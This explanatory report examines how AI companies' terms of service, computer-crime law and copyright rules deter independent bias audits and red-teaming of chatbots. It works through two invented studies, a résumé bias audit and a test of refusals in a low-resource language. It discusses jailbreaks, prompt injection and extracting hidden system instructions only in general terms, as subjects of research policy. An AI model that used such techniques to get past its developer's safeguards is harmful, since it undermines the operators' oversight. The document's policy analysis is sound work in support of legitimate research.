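# How Company Control of Access Deters Independent Research on AI Safety and Bias

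## Who can test an AI model, and with whose permission

In independent AI research, AI models are tested by people whom the developers have not hired, paid or selected, and whose only contract with a developer is the terms every user accepts. These people include university groups, journalists, nonprofit organizations and hobbyists. They look for flaws, meaning any model behavior that causes or risks harm, such as security holes, unsafe answers and unequal treatment of people. Two common kinds of test are the bias audit and the safeguard test. A bias audit checks whether a model treats people differently by race, sex, dialect or another group trait, often by using matched inputs that differ only in that trait. In a safeguard test, also known as red teaming, researchers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse.

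Most widely used models run on their developers' own computers, and outsiders reach them through accounts. To open an account, a user must accept the terms of service, a contract that may forbid the inputs a tester needs to send. The developer can close the account of anyone who breaks it. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute blog post that accompanied an open letter of March 2024, only a fairly small group of researchers, chosen by the companies, had legal authorization to probe models already on the market for flaws. Critics say this has a chilling effect, scaring other people away from useful work, but the size of that effect is harder to establish.

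The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that general-purpose models have more possible risks than small corporate safety teams can check, while thousands of researchers at US universities are eager to help. That is a reason to let outsiders test models, but it doesn't show that they find problems the companies miss. A post from the Knight First Amendment Institute offers some support for that claim. It credits independent testers with finding a wide range of jailbreaks, as well as flaws involving bias and copyright that were often unanticipated.

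### Hosted and downloadable models

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training sets the weights. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model, so access depends largely on what the developer does with that file.

Some developers publish their model's weights, which a tester can download to run the model on her own machines or rented ones. She can send it any number of inputs, keep the same version for years, repeat an old experiment exactly, and examine the calculations that led to an answer. The developer doesn't see what she asks. Downloadable models usually come with a license, which can forbid certain uses, but the developer can't switch off a copy she has already downloaded.

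Other developers keep the weights to themselves and sell the use of the model, which is then called closed or hosted, as a service. People use it through an app or a website. Programs use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which software sends requests, and identify themselves with a secret key that belongs to an account. Each request goes to the company's servers, where the company may add its own instructions and filter the request. The company may also filter the model's answer before sending it back, and it can keep a record of the whole exchange.

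A tester sees only the output and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. The company can cap the number of requests she makes, replace the model with a newer version halfway through her study, or retire the old one before anybody else has tried to reproduce her results. It can also suspend her account, which stops the study and everything else she was doing on that account. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the risk of suspension may be enough to deter researchers who need their accounts for other work, even if nobody threatens to sue.

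A researcher could avoid company control of access by testing only downloadable models, and for some questions she should. For example, they are better for studying how bias arises inside a network, because she can examine their internals. But results from one model may not apply to another. Even when a developer runs a chatbot on weights it has published, the chatbot comes with instructions and filters that the download lacks. A researcher who wants to know how a particular commercial product treats the public therefore has to test that product.

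That public is very large. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced in July that the chatbot had passed 1 billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. By September 29 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on October 28 that the company's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google counts monthly users, so its figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Gemini gained 350 million users in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

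### Two example studies

Two invented studies show what a tester needs from a hosted model. Neither requires the weights or a desk at the company.

Study A is a bias audit by a researcher with no tie to any AI company, who wants to know whether a popular chatbot judges job applicants differently by race. She writes 1,000 résumés and makes two copies of each, identical except for the applicant's name. One name is more common among white Americans, the other among Black Americans. She sends each of the 2,000 copies to the chatbot in a fresh conversation and asks, in the same words every time, whether the employer should invite this person to an interview.

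Most pairs will get the same answer twice, and those pairs tell her nothing about a gap. She counts the pairs that split. If the chatbot treats the two groups alike, the splits should favor each group about equally often, apart from chance. Her estimate of the gap is the number of pairs in which only the white-sounding name got an interview, minus the number in which only the Black-sounding name did, divided by the number of pairs. When the gap is small, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

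1.96 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of them that split. Suppose one pair in ten splits. With 1,000 pairs the margin is about 2 percentage points either way, so a true gap of 4 points would probably show up. If the company suspends her account after the first 200 résumés, she has 100 pairs and a margin of about 6 points, and the same gap could easily vanish into the noise. Half-finished audits of this sort are close to worthless, which makes a sudden suspension more costly than the lost days alone suggest.

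Study A would put a trivial load on the company's machines, so server capacity is unlikely to be among a developer's reasons for stopping it. Rijo reports that Google's API traffic has reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. At roughly 1,000 tokens a résumé, the study's inputs would equal about four thousandths of a second of that traffic.

Study B tests the chatbot's safeguards. Two researchers, one a native speaker of a little-studied language, want to know whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests in that language as reliably as in English. They take a fixed set of requests that it refuses in English and send them in the other language. They also send harmless requests in both languages, because a chatbot that barely understood the less-studied one and answered nothing in it would otherwise look perfectly safe. The native speaker reads every answer and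 marks it as a refusal, a useless answer, or real help. The main result is the refusal rate for dangerous requests in each language.

The Knight First Amendment Institute lists AI models' weaknesses in low-resource languages, those with little written material to train on, among the problems independent red teamers have already found.

To the company, Study A looks like traffic from a recruiting firm, though perhaps unusually repetitive. Study B looks like someone trying to get dangerous help, because it sends the same inputs that such a person would. The text of a request can't prove that the sender means to count the refusals and report them.

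### The rungs of access

What a tester may do depends on her standing with the developer. From the least access to the most, the rungs run roughly as follows:

- Ordinary user: uses the app or website, free or by subscription, under the standard terms.
- Paying developer: sends requests by program through the API and pays by volume.
- Researcher access program: applies to the developer for free credits, extra models or special permissions.
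- Verified access: gets loosened safeguards after the developer has checked her identity and purpose.
- Contracted evaluator: tests a model under an agreement with the developer, sometimes before release.
- Embedded evaluator: works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

The order is approximate, since companies draw the lines in different places and one person can have more than one level of access. Up to the level of paying developer, almost anyone can sign up, and the AI company's main power is to revoke access. The important change comes above that level, where the company also decides whom to let in. Being selected takes away at least part of a tester's independence.

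Studies A and B are both best run through a paid developer account. An ordinary user could in theory paste in 2,000 résumés by hand, but it would take weeks, and the app might carry traces of one conversation into the next. A researcher access program would help with the bill and might provide prior authorization, which is the AI company's permission for a test that its terms otherwise forbid, but the researcher would have to apply and wait. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the research paper behind the open letter, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that independent evaluation is a critical way to identify risks. Their abstract calls researcher access programs "an inadequate substitute" for independent access, partly because they find the programs short of funds and tied to corporate incentives.

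Verified access is a poor fit for Study B because the researchers want to measure the safeguards that everyone else encounters. If the developer loosens those safeguards for them, they will be testing a product that the public doesn't have. They need the ordinary chatbot and an assurance that the developer won't close their account because of the experiment.

### How the dispute began

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary AI safety commitments from seven companies. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, listed them in its notice *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Eight more companies made commitments that September. In March 2024 several hundred researchers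 signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and account suspensions. Good-faith testing is done to find and fix flaws in a way meant to avoid harm. The researchers complained that the companies had invited outside scrutiny while their terms of service still prohibited much of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute named six developers whose terms often barred such research: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. All except Midjourney had joined the July 2023 commitments.

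It is less clear whether the companies had broken their commitments, because the wording was open to interpretation. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a commitment to encourage outsiders to report "issues and vulnerabilities", including through bug bounties, which are cash rewards for people who report weaknesses. The September text, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), refers to vulnerabilities and lists the promise under security. Study B could fairly be called a search for a vulnerability, but the case for Study A is weaker. The July commitments cover bias under public trust. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment* (2023), from the American standards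 body ANSI, lists a promise to prioritize research on societal risks, including "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". A company could fund such research itself, refuse access to every outside auditor, and still say that it had kept that promise.

The same commitments also made company accounts more important to outside researchers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies agreed to guard the weights of unreleased models as "core intellectual property" and to restrict them to staff who needed them for their jobs. There are sound security reasons for this, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. But outsiders who accepted the invitation to look for flaws in a closed model would have to work through the company's servers and under its terms.

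By March 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ran bug bounties, and some companies offered legal protection for security research. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that these protections generally covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. OpenAI also protected academic research on model safety. Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed deliberate stress testing of its API but did not explicitly promise legal protection.

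## What the terms of service forbid

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts several documents. The usage policy lists forbidden uses and usually applies to every customer. A separate contract governs either the app or the API, and a tester needs to know which one she has accepted, because a script allowed under one may violate the other. Some features also have their own rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which cover image input among other things, override the company's main contract wherever the two conflict.

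### Bypassing safeguards

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The policy forbids users to intentionally bypass or interfere with guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The ban also covers "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Anthropic's two examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read). The policy has no form, criteria or deadline for researchers who want to request authorization.

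OpenAI's ban is broader. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and, as a separate item, "unsolicited safety testing". A tester can therefore break the rule on safety testing without getting past any safeguard, even if the chatbot refuses every request. The *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, also forbid them to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract for API customers has nearly the same wording.

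The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now appears under the name SpaceXSI and has the bluntest wording. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Users may circumvent safeguards only if they belong to "an official Red Team" or have the company's "official written consent". An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing". The new wording is stricter but clearer, because a tester can tell whether she has written consent.

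Google's written terms are the most lenient of the four. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that helps people get around safety filters, and gives "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" as the example. A help page of the same name lists prompt injection among the signs of misuse that Google looks for with automated systems and human reviewers. But Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where public benefits outweigh the harms. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalistic and academic work.

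For *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) read five companies' terms in November 2025. All five had rules against abusing the platform, often covering attempts to breach guardrails or get around a ban. The researchers report no research exception at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer and one of the five. They did not include Meta, whose terms the Knight First Amendment Institute had criticized in 2024.

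### Scripts, extra accounts and reuse of answers

Other clauses seem aimed at scrapers, spammers and rival developers, but they also restrict researchers. OpenAI forbids individual users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) repeat the ban and limit ChatGPT for Teachers accounts to educational work, so a lecturer can't use one to get around it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit bots and scripts, except for access through an API key. OpenAI's API customers may not extract data "other than as permitted through the Services", which shouldn't affect a tester who uses the API in the ordinary way.

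Anthropic forbids users from opening multiple accounts to avoid detection, circumvent guardrails, or send similar inputs that would break its policy anyway. A researcher who opens a second account to test whether the first one's history affects the answers probably doesn't break this rule. But if Anthropic has closed her first account, opening another to finish the study is itself a breach.

The companies also restrict training on a model's answers, and Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI. Suppose a researcher has a chatbot label 5,000 answers as refusals or real help, then trains a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest. Anthropic forbids using outputs to train an AI model without authorization, which covers her classifier. OpenAI restricts training only for models intended as alternatives to its own models or services, so it would probably allow the classifier.

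Publishing the data is less straightforward. OpenAI applies its training rule to evaluation outputs that someone later supplies to train a competing model. A researcher who posts her transcripts so that others can check them isn't supplying them for that purpose, but a competitor could still download them. The API contract of May 2025 also forbids customers to use OpenAI's name on their websites or in their media without written permission. OpenAI presumably wrote this clause, headed "No Publicity", to stop unauthorized endorsements, but read literally it would also cover a university web page announcing an audit of an OpenAI model.

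### Five companies' terms side by side

Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They started with Anthropic's, which were the most comprehensive, and copied every clause into a table. They then checked the other four companies' terms against it, added any clauses Anthropic's lacked, and sorted them all into 15 categories. They used Anthropic's September 2025 rules, which the company had announced in *Usage policy update* (2025).

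| Companies with terms in the category | Categories |
|---|---|
| All five | Illegal activity; violence and hate; child safety; abuse of the platform |
| All but DeepSeek | Fraud; high-risk uses |
| All but Google | Privacy and identity |
| All but xAI | Harmful content, such as bullying or promotion of suicide |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Misinformation; interference with democratic processes |
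| Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek | Attacks on computer systems |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google | Sexually explicit content |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Weapons; surveillance and criminal justice |
| Anthropic | Critical infrastructure |

A company missing from a row may still forbid the activity. The researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, so companies with shorter policies look more permissive than they are. For example, Google is missing from the privacy row, but its policy, unchanged since December 2024, forbids content that violates other people's privacy or tracks them without consent.

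The paper is more useful on research that the terms neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid. OpenAI's ban on predicting crime from personal traits or profiling could stop security researchers from using its models to look for online signs of coming violence. The ban covers predictions based "solely" on those things, so it may allow more research than Davidson and colleagues suggest. OpenAI also required prior review of national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. They worry that projects with military funding would have to avoid the company's models. OpenAI has since set out its approval requirements, but it still decides case by case.

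Social scientists who study mood or personality through people's posts have a similar problem. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI forbids this only in workplaces and schools, but it also prohibits evaluating people by their social behavior or personal traits. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants for the length of an experiment, and a study that has people chat with a model they believe to be human could break the rules of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Davidson and colleagues found no clear exception for academic work. They had little doubt that the terms prohibit safeguard tests, however important the work. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine studies under ethical oversight.

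They worked from documents alone and say that interviewing affected researchers would be a useful next step. Their evidence shows what a careful reader of the terms has reason to worry about, but not how many researchers have changed their plans because of it.

### Where the doubt comes from

Some of the doubt arises because OpenAI's usage policies don't define "unsolicited" or "safety testing". A public bug bounty might count as solicitation, at least for the problems it covers. In 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI's legal protections extended to academic research on model safety, but the current policies don't repeat that protection beside the ban. They do allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" if it stays "within these boundaries". Because that sentence appears in the part about training other models, the boundaries could be the training rules alone or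 the whole policy. Checking how often a model refuses dangerous requests is surely a kind of model evaluation, so the policy seems to both permit and forbid it.

Anthropic's consumer terms contain an even vaguer clause. App users may not do anything that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report of bias or a jailbreak in Claude could damage Anthropic's reputation. A court might not read the clause as forbidding such reports, but a graduate student deciding whether to start a project is unlikely to know how a court would rule. The clause is in the contract for the app, so testers who use the API have less reason to worry about it.

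A clear rule can also create doubt if the company grants permission at its discretion. OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" after weighing who the partner is, what it proposes to do, and what safeguards and compliance commitments it offers. The policy's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Google's exceptions sound more generous, but it may be impossible to confirm one in advance. In *Content policy clarification*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked about a commercial service that turns photographs of children into illustrations. A respondent wrote that the company gives no "documented approvals for individual use cases". One forum reply about a commercial service is weak evidence of how Google would treat a university. Still, a researcher who relied on the scientific exception would have to decide for herself whether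 it covered her work and hope that Google agreed.

A researcher also can't take much comfort from earlier studies that went unpunished. OpenAI states in its consumer terms that failing to enforce a rule doesn't waive its right to enforce it later.

Finally, the rules can change during a study. Anthropic may revise its consumer terms at its discretion, and users accept the new terms by continuing to use the service after Anthropic posts them. OpenAI promises individual users 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" them. Its other changes apply as soon as they appear on its website, and a user may not notice them.

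In practice, both companies have recently given reasonable notice of changes. Anthropic announced its 2026 policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI announced its own 30 days before. Anthropic also promises to email users when it updates the usage policy or its commercial terms. But a month's notice is of limited use to a researcher halfway through a two-year grant. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021, so a long project may well begin under one set of rules and end under another.

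### Exceptions that help some testers

Anthropic's section on attacking computer systems makes an exception for security research on systems that the researcher owns or operates, research that the system's owner has authorized, and research within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure policy. A programmer can therefore use Claude to look for holes in her own server. But she can't look for flaws in Claude on the same grounds, because Claude belongs to Anthropic, and the jailbreaking rule is in another section, to which the exception doesn't apply.

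Testers also have an exemption from Anthropic's new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Safety researchers sometimes put a model under hostile pressure to see whether it gives way, so an unqualified ban would have given them another reason to worry. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company's announcement exempted "model testing and research", along with ordinary frustration and dark fiction. *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News, 2026) quotes Anthropic as limiting the ban to extreme cases. The clause in the policy itself doesn't mention research, so testers have to rely on the announcement and the word "needless". The exemption applies only to this rule, and testers still need permission to jailbreak Claude.

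### Study B under the current rules

Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, breaches OpenAI's rules on any plain reading, because the researchers are testing safety and OpenAI hasn't asked them to. Whether they also circumvent a safeguard is arguable. They use a language that some of the chatbot's customers speak every day, without any trick, but they chose requests that the chatbot refuses in English to find out whether changing the language changes the answer.

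The study probably breaches Anthropic's rules, because the researchers are instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, which the clause covers. They could say that they don't intend to bypass anything and would welcome a refusal every time, and Anthropic does state that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Some of their requests may break other rules as well. Anthropic's ban on promoting suicide gives "soliciting methods" as an example, with no exception for people testing whether the model will refuse. This applies to requests in any language, including English.

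SpaceXSI doesn't define "adversarial prompting", but the term seems to cover a set of requests chosen to expose a weakness, so the researchers would be wise to get written consent. Asking in another language might count as "manipulating the model" under Google's terms, but if it did, the researchers would have a decent claim to the scientific exception. The harmless requests they send for comparison should be allowed under every company's terms.

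Researchers working together also have to decide how to share the work. OpenAI's API contract prohibits two people from using one login. If each researcher opens an account with Anthropic and both send the same dangerous requests, they come close to violating its ban on using several accounts to send similar inputs that break the policy. Separate logins under one organization would be safer, but they wouldn't make the test itself permissible.

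### Study A under the current rules

No company forbids Study A, the résumé comparison, as plainly as OpenAI forbids Study B. The researcher asks for nothing dangerous and has no safeguard to bypass. Anthropic even invites users to report outputs they consider biased, although that isn't quite permission to test for bias deliberately.

Several other clauses are relevant to Study A but don't clearly forbid it. Anthropic treats screening job candidates as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the recommendation and the applicant must know that AI was involved. Study A has no applicants, and nobody acts on the answers. Anthropic also excludes internal research and analysis that isn't the final recommendation. OpenAI and Google restrict automated employment decisions too, but their rules concern effects on real people.

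The invented applicants are a slightly harder case. Anthropic bans fake personas that mislead people, and Google bans impersonation "in order to deceive", but Study A deceives only a chatbot. Anthropic also forbids creating falsified documents, including employment records, under a heading about fraud. That rule would be easier to stretch to the study if the researcher had Claude write the résumés instead of writing them herself. SpaceXSI's wording comes closest to covering the study, since it prohibits fabricating "documents, records, identities, credentials" as abusive activity and doesn't mention intent to deceive.

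The risk grows if she tests a hiring product that an employer uses. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products built on Claude, and sending invented applicants through such a product could mislead a real recruiter. Such an audit would reveal more about discrimination in practice than Study A does, but it is harder to reconcile with the ban on fake personas.

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing remains a worry for the researcher because the company doesn't say whether safety includes fair treatment. She can argue that it doesn't, since the voluntary commitments of July 2023 listed bias under public trust rather than safety. She can also cite the line that permits model evaluation. A company is unlikely to call a résumé comparison a safety test, but the text doesn't rule it out.

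Restrictions on automated querying are a more practical limit. The researcher may run Study A by script through the API. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid scripts in the apps that the public uses, so to test those she would have to paste in the résumés by hand. This restriction hurts bias audits more than many safeguard tests, because one harmful answer can prove that a safeguard has a gap, while Study A needs hundreds of résumé pairs. An older version of xAI's enterprise *Terms of Service* went further and forbade customers to use tools to "benchmark any Services", which would have ruled out Study A even through the API.

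Bias researchers also run into rules against inferring protected traits. Before starting, the auditor might ask the chatbot which race it associates with each name, to check that the names signal race as intended. OpenAI forbids "inferring sensitive attributes" of individuals. Her names are invented, so she has a good argument that the rule doesn't apply, but that argument would be weaker if she had taken full names from a public register.

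The conflict is sharper with photographs. OpenAI doesn't let users infer sensitive information about a person from an image, and Anthropic forbids systems that sort people by race using biometric data. These rules protect people from profiling, but they also hinder a researcher who wants to know whether a model guesses people's race from their faces, and how often it gets darker-skinned people wrong. She could cite Anthropic's exemption for aggregated or anonymized analysis, provided she didn't use the results for a prohibited purpose. OpenAI's image rule has no such exemption.

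## Contract, computer-crime and copyright law

A researcher who violates an AI company's terms has usually broken a contract. Most tests of an AI model probably don't also break computer-crime or copyright law, though some may. This conclusion rests largely on cases about job sites, a police database and social networks, so it is partly a guess about how judges would treat a chatbot.

### Breach of contract

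US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, as long as the user had a fair chance to read them. If the user breaks them, the company's quickest remedy is to end the contract and close the account, which it can do without a judge's permission or proof of loss.

Damages are harder to win because the company would have to prove that the breach caused a loss, that the loss was foreseeable when the researcher signed up, and roughly how large it was. Courts don't ordinarily award punitive damages for breach of contract. Study A, the résumé comparison, for example, uses 2,000 résumés, or about 2 million tokens. If the API charged $5 per million tokens, the researcher would pay the company about $10 for the input. Apart from any staff time spent on her account, the company would gain slightly from the breach.

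The company could claim more for Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, because its employees might spend hours investigating what looked like an attack. But it could hardly charge the researchers for closing a gap in its safeguards, because the gap already existed when they found it.

A developer's largest loss would probably come from bad publicity, and American courts are wary of letting a company recover that from someone who told the truth. In the 1990s two ABC television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how its stores handled food. Food Lion sued over the deception, not for libel, and a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. In 1999 a federal appeals court cut the total to $2 and refused to let Food Lion recover for the effects of the broadcast without meeting the constitutional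 standard for defamation. The case is only a partial guide because Food Lion's claims weren't for breach of a website's terms, but a developer that sued over an accurate audit would probably face the same objection.

A company can avoid some of these problems by setting the damages in the contract. In 2024 the social network X set damages of $15,000 per million posts for people who break its terms by viewing more than a million posts in a day. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty. A company can also ask a judge to order a researcher to stop testing. Even a weak lawsuit would be expensive to fight, because each side in an American case usually pays its own lawyers, and a researcher who won could still owe more in legal fees than her grant was worth.

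### When breaking the terms is a computer crime

The 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It also lets victims sue. For years, courts disagreed about whether people committed a crime if they were allowed to use a computer but used it in a forbidden way.

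*Sandvig v. Barr* arose from that disagreement and is the closest of these cases to Study A. A group of researchers sued the US government in 2016 because they feared prosecution for testing whether hiring websites discriminated. Two of them, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to invent job seekers and jobs, then see whether race, sex or age affected how a site ranked the candidates. The sites' terms prohibited false information. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking those terms for the research would not violate the CFAA. He reasoned that a contrary reading would let every website owner decide what counts as a crime. Because the planned research wasn't a crime under the CFAA, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected it. The ruling helps auditors, but it came from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges.

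The Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or databases, and not by looking at permitted information for an improper reason. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether a person can enter that part of the system.

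The ruling helps anyone who tests a chatbot through her own account, because the company has given her access and she sends text and reads replies like any other customer. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too. A developer could still argue that its terms barred testers from access, although the justices' worry about criminalizing everyday computer use counts against that reading.

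The developer could also argue that its safeguards are gates and that a jailbreak gets past one. This argument is weak against Study B because the CFAA concerns information in a computer that the user isn't entitled to obtain, and the chatbot generates its answers on the spot rather than retrieving them from restricted files. The argument would be stronger against a tester who got a chatbot to reveal hidden instructions from its developer, since that text already existed and the developer meant to keep it private.

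*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is of limited help to AI researchers because it concerned public web pages, and companies usually restrict access to their hosted AI models. The company hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and in 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022, after the Supreme Court asked it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*, the federal appeals court for the western states decided that collecting data open to everyone probably didn't violate the CFAA.

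In late 2022, a trial judge ruled for LinkedIn on its contract claim, finding that hiQ had broken the user agreement by scraping the site and by having contractors create false identities on it. hiQ then settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. A commercial scraper is a much easier target than a university lab, so the sum is a poor guide to what a researcher might owe. But a tester can be safe from the anti-hacking law and still lose a contract case over the same conduct.

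A researcher's risk under the CFAA rises if she continues after the company has told her to leave. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that later decided *hiQ* held that breaking a website's terms wasn't enough for liability under the CFAA. But Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media accounts in one place, had kept using Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop, and had switched internet addresses to get around a block. The court held that this was access without authorization. A researcher who opens a new account to finish Study A after her first is closed therefore faces much more legal risk than when she began. An automatic suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and it isn't clear how much notice a court would require.

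A company that sues under the CFAA normally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating. At $200 an hour, 25 hours of staff time would reach that threshold. Investigating Study A probably wouldn't take that long, but investigating Study B might.

State laws also apply. California's computer-crime statute matters most because many AI companies are based there. It is broader than the CFAA in some respects. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the same appeals court held that a company hadn't violated that statute by downloading material it was allowed to have, even though it used automated tools that the website's terms prohibited. A researcher who ran Study A by script in a consumer app could make a similar argument.

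### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to improve the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

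Study B fits this definition fairly well if a safeguard that fails in one language counts as a vulnerability. Study A doesn't fit easily, because few people would call biased hiring advice a security flaw. Another part of the policy helps Study A more. It lists breaches of terms that don't by themselves justify federal charges, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. The *Sandvig* researchers wanted to do something very close to this, and Study A doesn't go as far because it needs no invented accounts.

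The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the department can rewrite it. It doesn't stop a company from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges under state law. Newer state proposals on AI may not help either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, introduced a voluntary framework that would give outside AI researchers legal clarity, as Johnson reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

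### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about pirated films and music. But copyright also protects software, and a chatbot's safeguards somewhat resemble these technical locks.

Much of the concern comes from the penalties. A winning plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without having to prove a loss. If the researchers in Study B sent 400 dangerous requests and a court treated each as a separate act, they would owe between $80,000 and $1 million for a study that might have caused no measurable harm.

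Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that section 1201 itself is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or is likely to. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains the outcome of AI researchers' request for an exemption.

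In June 2023, the Copyright Office invited proposals for new exemptions from Section 1201. A petitioner named Weiss requested one for research into racial, gender and other biases in generative AI models. That October, IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) listed the proposal among seven new classes that the Office would open for comment.

Supporters, including HackerOne and a group of academics, then broadened it to "trustworthiness" research, which also covered harmful outputs and copyright infringement. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but the supporters feared it might not protect someone looking for discrimination. They named three kinds of barrier: accounts that a company can revoke, limits on how fast users may send requests, and safeguards that block certain inputs or answers.

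Three groups filed objections: ACT, which represents app developers; the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. None of the AI developers whose services the researchers had discussed filed an objection. The disc organizations worried that an exemption for AI systems would extend to any disc player with AI. ACT thought the proposal had no clear limits and that lawmakers should settle the matter.

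The opponents' best argument was that the researchers hadn't shown which technical access controls they needed to bypass, and that their real obstacle was the companies' terms of service. At the hearing in April 2024, a representative of Joint Creators II pointed out that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner both supported the researchers, writing to the Office about the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. In September 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, backed an exemption modeled on the one for security research. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), however, NTIA doubted that several of the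 supposed locks came under section 1201 at all. If the Register shared those doubts, NTIA wanted her to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened research.

### Why the Office refused

The Copyright Office rejected the proposed exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog reported in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register, Shira Perlmutter, didn't dispute the value of the research. She thought it probably didn't infringe anyone's copyright, and that if a company had a claim, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers.

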